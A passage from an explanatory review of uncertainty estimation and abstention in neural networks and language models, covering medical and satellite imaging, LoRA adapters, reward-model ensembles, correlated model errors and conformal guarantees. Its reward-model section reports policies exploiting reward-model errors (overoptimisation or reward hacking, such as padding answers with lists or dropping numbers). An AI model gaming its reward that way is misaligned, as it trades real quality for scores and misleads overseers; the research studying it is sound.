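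Wang and colleagues also tested the difference between the highest and lowest entropy within those ranges, the formula that improved detection in the *probly* benchmark. This score beat the disagreement score when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10. When the familiar images were photographs of ships, it was the worst of the six scores at detecting both ships from other collections and corrupted pictures. A formula chosen on one dataset may therefore not be the best on another.

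### Referring eye scans to a doctor

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a system refers the right cases to a doctor, which calibration and entropy don't show directly. The networks had to decide whether a scan of the retina showed at least moderate diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The system sent the scans with the highest total uncertainty to a doctor.

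To test the effect of a change in disease severity, the researchers trained networks on scans with no, mild or moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 severe cases. The more scans each system referred, the more accurate it was on the rest. Monte Carlo dropout made no errors once it had referred about half, while a single network had to refer more to reach zero errors. Several variational methods did worse than the single network, and some networks, including the mean-field ones, missed severe cases while showing little uncertainty.

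The shift was fairly gentle because many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease. Every severe scan also had the same correct answer, so the test measured only how well the systems caught missed disease and could not reveal false alarms.

In the other test, the researchers trained the networks on 35,126 scans from the United States and tested them on 2,929 scans from India, where the patients and cameras were different. The table shows selective risk, the error rate on the scans the system kept, calculated from the networks' accuracies. Each deep ensemble had three members.

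| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.4% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% | 2.6% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Mean-field network | 14.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 12.2% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

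If a system referred scans at random, its error rate would on average be the same on the scans it referred and the scans it kept. Dropout came close to this in India, where the error rates imply that it was wrong on about 14.5% of the scans it referred and 11.9% of those it kept. On American scans the figures were 15.6% and 2.6%. Dropout's accuracy was only four percentage points lower in India, but its uncertainty score had lost most of its ability to identify errors.

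The mean-field networks were among the weakest on scans from the same source as their training data, but among the best at choosing which scans from India to refer. Combining three of them improved the results further. The deep ensemble fell in between. Referring half of the scans cut its error rate by about two-fifths, but referring more made the error rate on the remaining scans rise again.

Band and colleagues judge most of the methods more harshly, because they measure performance under the country shift mainly by AUC, the chance that a random diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a random healthy one. The deep ensemble's AUC fell from 94% with no referrals to 67% on the scans it kept after referring 70%. For dropout it fell from 94% to 65%, while for the mean-field network it rose from 91% to 93%. They conclude that for most methods, referral by uncertainty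 did no better than random referral and harmed performance.

The AUC can be low even when the error rate is low, because referral changes the mix of scans that remain. Suppose a system keeps scans of 90 healthy eyes and 10 diseased ones and gives them all the same tiny probability of disease. It is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is 50%. A low AUC at a high referral rate can therefore mean that the remaining errors are diseased eyes the system confidently classified as healthy, which are the errors a clinic would most want to refer. The error rates still show that the deep ensemble's referrals were useful up to a point.

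An ordinary check would not have revealed any of this. With no referrals, every method had a higher AUC in India than in the United States. Britain's National Health Service sets a minimum standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for such systems. Only the dropout methods met it on American scans, but nearly all the methods met it on Indian scans.

These results do not test the disagreement score, because the systems chose which scans to refer by total uncertainty.

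### New hospitals and scanners

Wang and colleagues used disagreement to decide when to abstain in a test on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. They trained on slides from three hospitals that used one make of scanner, then tested on the two hospitals that used other makes. They report accuracy averaged over all rates of abstention. This average fell from 0.974 at the familiar hospitals to 0.958 at the new ones for deep ensembles of five networks, and from 0.974 to 0.969 for BatchEnsemble. It barely changed for variational inference. Dropout appeared to improve, from 0.904 to 0.951, but its results at the familiar hospitals varied too much between training runs to show a real improvement.

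This decline is much milder than the one on the Indian eye scans. The average also reflects overall accuracy, so it can't show exactly how much of the order survived. But accuracy stayed high throughout, so abstention had not collapsed. The researchers also trained on strongly altered copies of the slides, which may have prepared the networks for the new scanners.

The deep ensemble did worse at the new hospitals than all three ensembles in the study that need less compute, contrary to the pattern in the 2019 benchmark. Changing the formula did not reverse this. With the best of the six scores, the deep ensemble reached 0.962 and BatchEnsemble 0.974. The study had no single network for comparison, so it does not show how much any of the ensembles gained from having several members.

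*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a hospital adopts a complete abstention rule, including its thresholds. A five-member ensemble, trained on 5,000 images, judged whether a lump was cancerous. If the disagreement score was above a threshold, the system sent the image to a radiologist. Otherwise, it advised against a biopsy when the averaged probability of cancer was very low, recommended one when it was very high, and sent the image to a radiologist when it was in between.

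On held-out images from the same dataset, the system referred 31% in total, with the disagreement threshold set to let through about 80%. It advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 cancers. The researchers then froze the setup and tested a new ensemble, trained in the same way, on 614 images from another dataset. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.014 to 0.190, and the system referred 84% of the images.

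The two referral rates are not directly comparable, because Sadib and colleagues used a stricter rule on the new dataset. At the disagreement step, that rule let through only about half of the familiar images, so it would have referred roughly half or more of the images in the original dataset too. The rise to 84% is still large. It is partly the right response, since the system answered less often when the ensemble was less accurate, but referring five images in six saves the radiologist little work.

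Part of this shift came from the datasets themselves. Cancers made up 72% of the original images and 38% of the new ones, which would worsen the calibration of any model that had learned the old proportion. The researchers also had to crop the lumps differently in the two datasets. They could not rule out that images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets of the original data, which would make the original results look better than they should.

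Even on the familiar images, disagreement was the worst of three scores at ranking errors last. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.045 for disagreement, 0.036 for the variance of the predictions and 0.031 for the averaged confidence. Sadib and colleagues kept disagreement as their main score because they set out to study it.

### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite and aerial photographs, reports a more complete breakdown. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features, without changing the encoders themselves. They then tested each classifier on four datasets with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

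Accuracy averaged 84% on clean images, 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Confidence fell much more slowly. For the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.03 to 0.40 and then to 0.56. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. This gain shrank to about zero as the cloud got heavier, and for a few encoders, dropping those predictions lowered accuracy.

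The shrinking benefit overstates how much the ranking worsens, because abstaining on 10% of the images can't help much when nearly all the answers are wrong. If a model's accuracy is a, abstaining with a perfect ranking could raise it to at most a/0.9. Lehmann and colleagues also report the excess area, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking. Dividing it by the excess for a random ranking, about −a ln a, gives the rescaled area that Paplhám and colleagues use, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (random). The rescaled areas in the last column of the table are only a rough guide, because they are calculated from average accuracies.

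| Cloud | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | Excess area | Excess area relative to a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9 points | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Medium (strength 3) | 34% | 4 points | 0.187 | 0.51 |
| Heaviest (strength 5) | 15% | 2 points | 0.201 | 0.71 |

The ranking therefore deteriorated badly, though it kept some information. Under the heaviest cloud, which covers the whole image, the classifiers should have abstained almost every time, but their confidence was not low enough to justify it. Averaged over the three kinds of damage, for about 10% of the test images the damage moved the features further than usual and the classifier still gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence.

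Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies for the poor calibration. Temperature scaling barely changed the gap for the satellite encoders under medium cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence under severe cloud, but on clean images its gap was three times as large as the linear classifier's. Under the heaviest cloud, ensembles of five classifiers reduced the gap by 0.18 for one encoder but increased it by 0.03 for another.

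All five ensemble members used the same features from the same encoder and differed only in the linear classifier on top, so they were not a deep ensemble in the usual sense. Fitting such a classifier has a single best solution, as in Jain and Bates's logistic regression, so different seeds should produce nearly the same classifier. The ensemble members were also trained with a different optimiser from the single classifier, which may explain some of the changes. The study does not report abstention results separately for each method. It is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, although it is strong evidence against relying on the confidence of a classifier built on frozen features.

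The encoders may explain why confidence stayed high. When the researchers damaged an image, the features from satellite encoders changed less than those from encoders trained on everyday photographs, with an average similarity of 0.82 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 means no change. Yet the satellite encoders lost just as much accuracy. The classifier computes its confidence from the features, so if they hardly change, its confidence probably won't fall much either. The link between stable features and overconfidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

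### Choosing a method before the shift

Engineers usually have to choose a method using familiar data, and these studies suggest that the choice transfers poorly. The calibration ranking of Lehmann and colleagues' encoders on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under medium cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). A hospital choosing among single networks on Band and colleagues' American scans would have picked dropout, the best of them at every referral rate. Dropout would have kept that advantage on severe cases, but the hospital would have lost nearly all the benefit of referral in India.

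Tests on familiar data can also make methods look more alike than they are. Blørstad and colleagues found that moving extreme rows into the test sets of three tabular classification datasets barely changed the methods' relative accuracy but widened the differences between their uncertainty estimates. On a dataset of speech sounds, the shift increased the differences in calibration among dropout and the two kinds of ensemble. BatchEnsemble's epistemic uncertainty rose most on that dataset, but dropout's was the highest in absolute terms.

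Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to anyone who needs one method for several purposes, because they were consistently among the best at abstaining, detecting foreign inputs and choosing examples to label. The evidence for abstention, however, comes from test data like the training data. Under shift, deep ensembles were the most reliable choice on corrupted photographs, but this was much less clear on scans and slides from new places. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that some of the ensembles' lead on shifted images comes from being more accurate to begin with.

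Only labelled cases from the new source can show whether the ranking still holds. A hospital could have a doctor check random samples of the scans the system would keep and those it would refer, then compare the error rates. In the country test, this comparison would have distinguished the deep ensemble, with error rates of about 8% on kept scans and 17% on referred ones, from dropout, with 12% and 14.5%. Their overall accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

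## Ensembles and Bayesian methods for language models and reward models

Most of the networks in these studies were small enough to train five or ten times, but few organisations can afford to train a large language model more than once. In many settings, even holding five such models in memory is impossible, as Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph note in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023). Engineers instead start with one network pretrained on a huge general collection of text and give each ensemble member its own short round of further training, called fine-tuning. All the members inherit any error in the pretrained network that fine-tuning doesn't correct.

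### Ensembles and posteriors over adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the fine-tuned part small enough to copy many times. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

Suppose W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W₀. The corrections for a whole network form an adapter. Ten adapters trained from different seeds make an ensemble that needs only one copy of the large network, although each prediction still takes ten runs.

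Bayesian methods can treat the adapter as uncertain and the pretrained weights as fixed. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared four such methods with adapter ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling:

- Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a bell curve around a finished adapter.
- BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A, learning a mean and a standard deviation for each of its weights.
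- ScalaBL, which Samplawski and others had developed earlier, learns a distribution over only a few numbers per layer (eight in the example above) and uses A and B to turn them into weight changes.
- TFB adds random noise to a finished adapter, using the most noise that keeps accuracy on familiar examples within a set tolerance. The spread therefore reflects how much noise the adapter can withstand, which is not the same as how much evidence it learned from.

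Fine-tuning on little data can make a model badly overconfident. On a small set of common-sense questions called Winogrande, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct answer fell from 19% to 7%. Bayesian methods improved the probabilities when there were few training examples, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew. On another set of questions, temperature scaling was about as good as the Bayesian methods BLoB and TFB, and it needs only one run of the model per prediction.

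Samplawski and colleagues also added heavy noise to medical images. An ordinary adapter remained fairly certain of its wrong answers, while the Bayesian methods were much less certain. This is only weak evidence about abstention, because a method that is unsure about everything could get the same result, and temperature scaling again did well. The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when the models chose which examples to label, where all except Laplace-LoRA gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning.

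The evidence on adapter ensembles is mixed. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that they were more accurate than Laplace-LoRA on a sentiment task and more than ten times as fast at prediction. Samplawski and colleagues found that BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL often beat adapter ensembles with less training time. A newer method, *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), used about 1.2 times the usual training compute. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 84%, but this does not show whether it improves abstention.

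All these methods treat the pretrained weights as exactly known, so ten adapters will probably all keep a pretraining error that the fine-tuning examples never mention. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by using the pretrained model as the prior for a five-member ensemble.

### Reward models

Experiments with reward models have measured how much an ensemble suffers when its members share a pretrained network. To train an assistant, engineers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model that scores responses accordingly. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. This training also leads the policy to responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward model receives awkward inputs much like those in the KWIK game. Eventually the scores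 keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and tried three ways to combine their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose five reward models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another 5, 5, 5, 1 and −1. The averages are 2 and 3, so averaging ranks the second response higher even though the models disagree about it. The minimum rule gives 2 and −1, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives 2 and −0.2, so both rank the first response, which the models agree on, higher.

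Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the possible rewards r, and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A very large β gives the average and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

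To measure real quality, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained network and all their training data, and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some tests, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

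One way to use a reward model is to generate many responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores did not.

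When Coste and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which hurt performance. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised the average, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty largely stopped the policy from moving towards responses on which the members disagreed.

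Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the sample of text each model saw. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. These 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about the responses of an optimised policy, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

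On one task, the policy generated up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the reward models chose one. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summaries to the policy's ordinary ones.

| Reward models that chose the summary | Preferred by the larger model |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

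The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some errors with the others, which could make all three figures too high. Judgments from a separate language model not trained on those data also favoured the ensembles' results, but showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

Even the members with different pretraining shared errors, which the policies exploited. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original posts. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong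 direction when responses are far from the training data.

Coste and colleagues' experiments were less suited to finding errors of this kind. They used the large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so responses that both it and the small models scored too highly would have looked like improvements.

Shared pretraining may also explain why a reward-model ensemble did poorly in a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they found that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that using it to choose examples to label was no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one language model. Some designs save computation by having members share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) has members share everything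 except the final layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers.

### Asking one model repeatedly

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an engineer can ask one model the same question several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, does this in three steps:

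1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, using a language model or a specialised tool to check. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If six of ten answers name one city, three name another and one names a third, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten name the same city, it is zero. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. For ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, the figure was 69%.

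Semantic entropy measures how much one model's answers vary, whereas the disagreement score measures how much several models differ from one another. In the usual decomposition, variation within one model counts as aleatoric uncertainty, but it can come from the model's ignorance instead. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one, even though the drug has a fixed target. Semantic entropy can detect ignorance of this kind, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

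Such repeated errors are common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full model's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent in only 62% of cases, and wrong in 36% of those. Although the two models had similar overall accuracy, a system that answers only when the samples agree would have been wrong less often with GPT-4.1 mini. These models date from 2025, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a small test of newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7.

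*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which a model gave at least 95% confidence. Consistency across samples separated errors from correct answers no better than chance. Other signals did better, but abstaining on the least certain fifth of the answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Because the study had already removed the answers a simple confidence threshold would reject, it shows how hard the remaining errors are to find, not how well abstention works overall.

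Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined entropy with a probe that uses signals from inside the model to predict whether an answer is correct. The combination was generally better than entropy alone at deciding when to abstain, across three question sets and four model families.

Newer models may also be better at abstaining on request. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that process both images and text. Methods that compare the meanings of several sampled answers were the most consistent overall, but for two of the newer or larger models, asking them to abstain when unsure worked best. Smaller, older models rarely abstained when asked.

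### Comparing different companies' models

Models from different companies have separate pretraining runs, so they may not repeat one another's errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used this to detect confident mistakes. They score the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1 and calculate three quantities for the model they want to check:

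- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a set of comparable models.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

If a model always gives the same answer, and that answer has an average similarity of 0.4 to the other models' answers, the model's aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and its total and epistemic uncertainties are both 0.6.

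Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using ten samples per question for both the aleatoric and the total score. The table shows four of the tasks. A lower area under the risk-coverage curve is better.

| Task | Accuracy at 80% coverage, aleatoric | Accuracy at 80% coverage, total | Area, aleatoric | Area, epistemic | Area, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
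| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 66.2% | 69.2% | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8% | 54.2% | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.195 |

Total uncertainty had the lowest area on all ten tasks. Epistemic uncertainty alone did worse than aleatoric uncertainty on seven of them, so cross-model disagreement helped mainly as an addition to the model's own inconsistency. The gains at 80% coverage were small or negative in these examples, so most of the improvement came from abstaining more often. On a set of factual questions, GPT-4o's total uncertainty was higher for a random error than for a random correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 59% for aleatoric uncertainty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 58% and 53%.

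The method works best when a question has one right answer and the models' wrong answers differ. It worked poorly for summaries, where two good summaries may have little in common. It also fails when the models all give the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on questions with up to ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

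Two models shared more errors if they came from the same company. They also shared more errors if both were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may account for some of these shared errors, because accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together when the key is wrong. Kim and colleagues also found agreement well above chance between models' errors in rating job applications, a task with no multiple-choice key.

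Shared errors limit the value of adding more models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth gives

k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.391),

which is 2.18 for nine models and can never exceed 2.6, however many models with the same correlation join. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. A system that answered only when they were unanimous would therefore answer at most 341 of the 1,000 items, and up to 15% of those answers could be wrong.

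Disagreement within an ensemble can show when to abstain, even if a majority vote is less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could agree on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of them. Answering only when all 15 agreed would have prevented nearly all the errors, but the system might also have abstained on many questions that most models got right.

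Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a group fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The models may have given different wrong answers, in which case a system that compares their answers could still abstain.

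Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models share no fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events, since two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss.

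Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a model from another family may help less than expected. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false statement at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose both error rates are 20%. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing both error rates to 15% lowers the rate of shared errors to 6.8%.

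One study compared 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model because it comes from another company may therefore help little unless that model is also accurate.

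Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models to judge a pair of statements such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, because it can't distinguish them from cases where both accept only the true one. The check can find fewer of the models' shared errors when the models are more consistent.

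## Guarantees that can be added to a network's uncertainty score

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and approximate Bayesian neural networks all produce an uncertainty score, but none provides a bound on the error rate among the inputs a model answers. Adding one requires labelled examples held out from training. Other additions give a guarantee about the epistemic uncertainty estimate instead of the error rate.

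### Thresholds with a proven error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers by confidence. The engineer supplies fresh labelled examples, a target error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose n of the examples pass a threshold and the classifier gets k of those wrong. The bound on selective risk is the value of b that solves

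Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. With any higher rate, so few errors would be less likely than δ.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration examples pass a threshold that the engineer fixed beforehand, and the network gets five of those 500 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%. With δ at 5%, the equation gives b = 2.1%, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 2.1%. Small samples give much weaker bounds. Five answers without an error, as in the earlier table of ten photographs, give a bound of 45%.

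Usually the engineer also wants to find the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle, then moves it to accept more examples if the bound is below the target and fewer otherwise. With 1,000 examples this search takes ten steps, and each step may use only a tenth of δ, which raises the bound in the example from 2.1% to 2.8%. If the score ranks answers badly, the final bound can still exceed the target, so the engineer has to check it.

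The proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed, although the search picks each one after counting errors on the same examples. An engineer can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one batch of examples and computing the bound on another, which also leaves all of δ for a single bound.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ set to 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1% and a CIFAR-10 classifier that was about 94% accurate, the system answered 79% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.9%. On harder tasks it answered far fewer, even with a target of 2%, covering 21% of the images on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet. The error rate on the test images stayed below the bound in every experiment.

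The guarantee holds whether the score is good or bad, but a network with a bad score can answer fewer inputs at the same guaranteed risk. When the ImageNet classifier answered 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with ordinary confidence as the score and more than 20% with the variance from Monte Carlo dropout. If an ensemble ranks errors better than a single network does, it can therefore answer more inputs without raising the guaranteed risk.

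The main assumption is that new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The bound also applies only to the average error rate over all the answers, so the permitted errors could all fall on one rare kind of photograph.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of labels instead of a single answer. It works on top of any classifier. With 99 calibration photographs and a target of 90%, a common version goes as follows:

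1. Run the trained classifier on the 99 photographs, which have labels but were not part of the training data.
2. Score each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, include every label that would score 0.85 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 15%.

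If the classifier gives a new photograph a 97% probability of showing a Soviet tank and 3% of showing an American one, the set contains only "Soviet". If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the set contains both labels. A system can answer when the set has exactly one label and abstain otherwise. With many classes, the set can also be empty, because every label can fall below 15%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. Papers on conformal prediction call this frequency "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of inputs that a model answers. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first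 90 places, in which case the set includes the true label. The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate.

The guarantee holds on average across inputs, so it gives little assurance about any one of them. If 90% of photographs are sunny and 10% cloudy, a method could meet a 90% guarantee by including the true label for every sunny photograph and missing it for every cloudy one. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a useful guarantee for each input is impossible without further assumptions. For numerical predictions, any method that met such a guarantee for every possible distribution would have to give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

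The 90% guarantee also gives little information about how accurate the system's answers are. With only two possible labels, a set containing both always includes the correct one, so all the misses occur in the other sets. The table shows what the guarantee permits for 1,000 photographs if no set is empty.

| Sets with one label (answers) | Sets with both labels (abstentions) | Misses | Error rate among answers |
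|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 800 | 100 | 50% |

The more often the system abstains, the weaker the implied limit on the error rate among the inputs it answers. An engineer who cares about that rate, called selective risk, should therefore bound it directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) points out that for about half of these sets, the system misses the true label more often than promised. A stronger guarantee covers the particular set the engineer has. With m calibration examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds its target by more than γ is at most exp(−2mγ²). For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, γ is 3.9 percentage points, so the engineer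 has to aim for 93.9% coverage to be confident of reaching 90%.

### Reweighting for a change in the inputs

Both kinds of guarantee can fail when the data change. Tibshirani and colleagues showed this with noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data, but 82.2% of the time when they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs.

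Their remedy is for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. It weights each calibration example by how common similar inputs are in the new data, divided by how common they are in the old data. Suppose 10% of the calibration photographs are cloudy, but 50% of the photographs in use are. Each cloudy calibration photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each sunny one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold is the score at or below which the examples make up 90% of the total weight. With the correct weights, the intervals for the wing data contained the true value 90.8% of the time.

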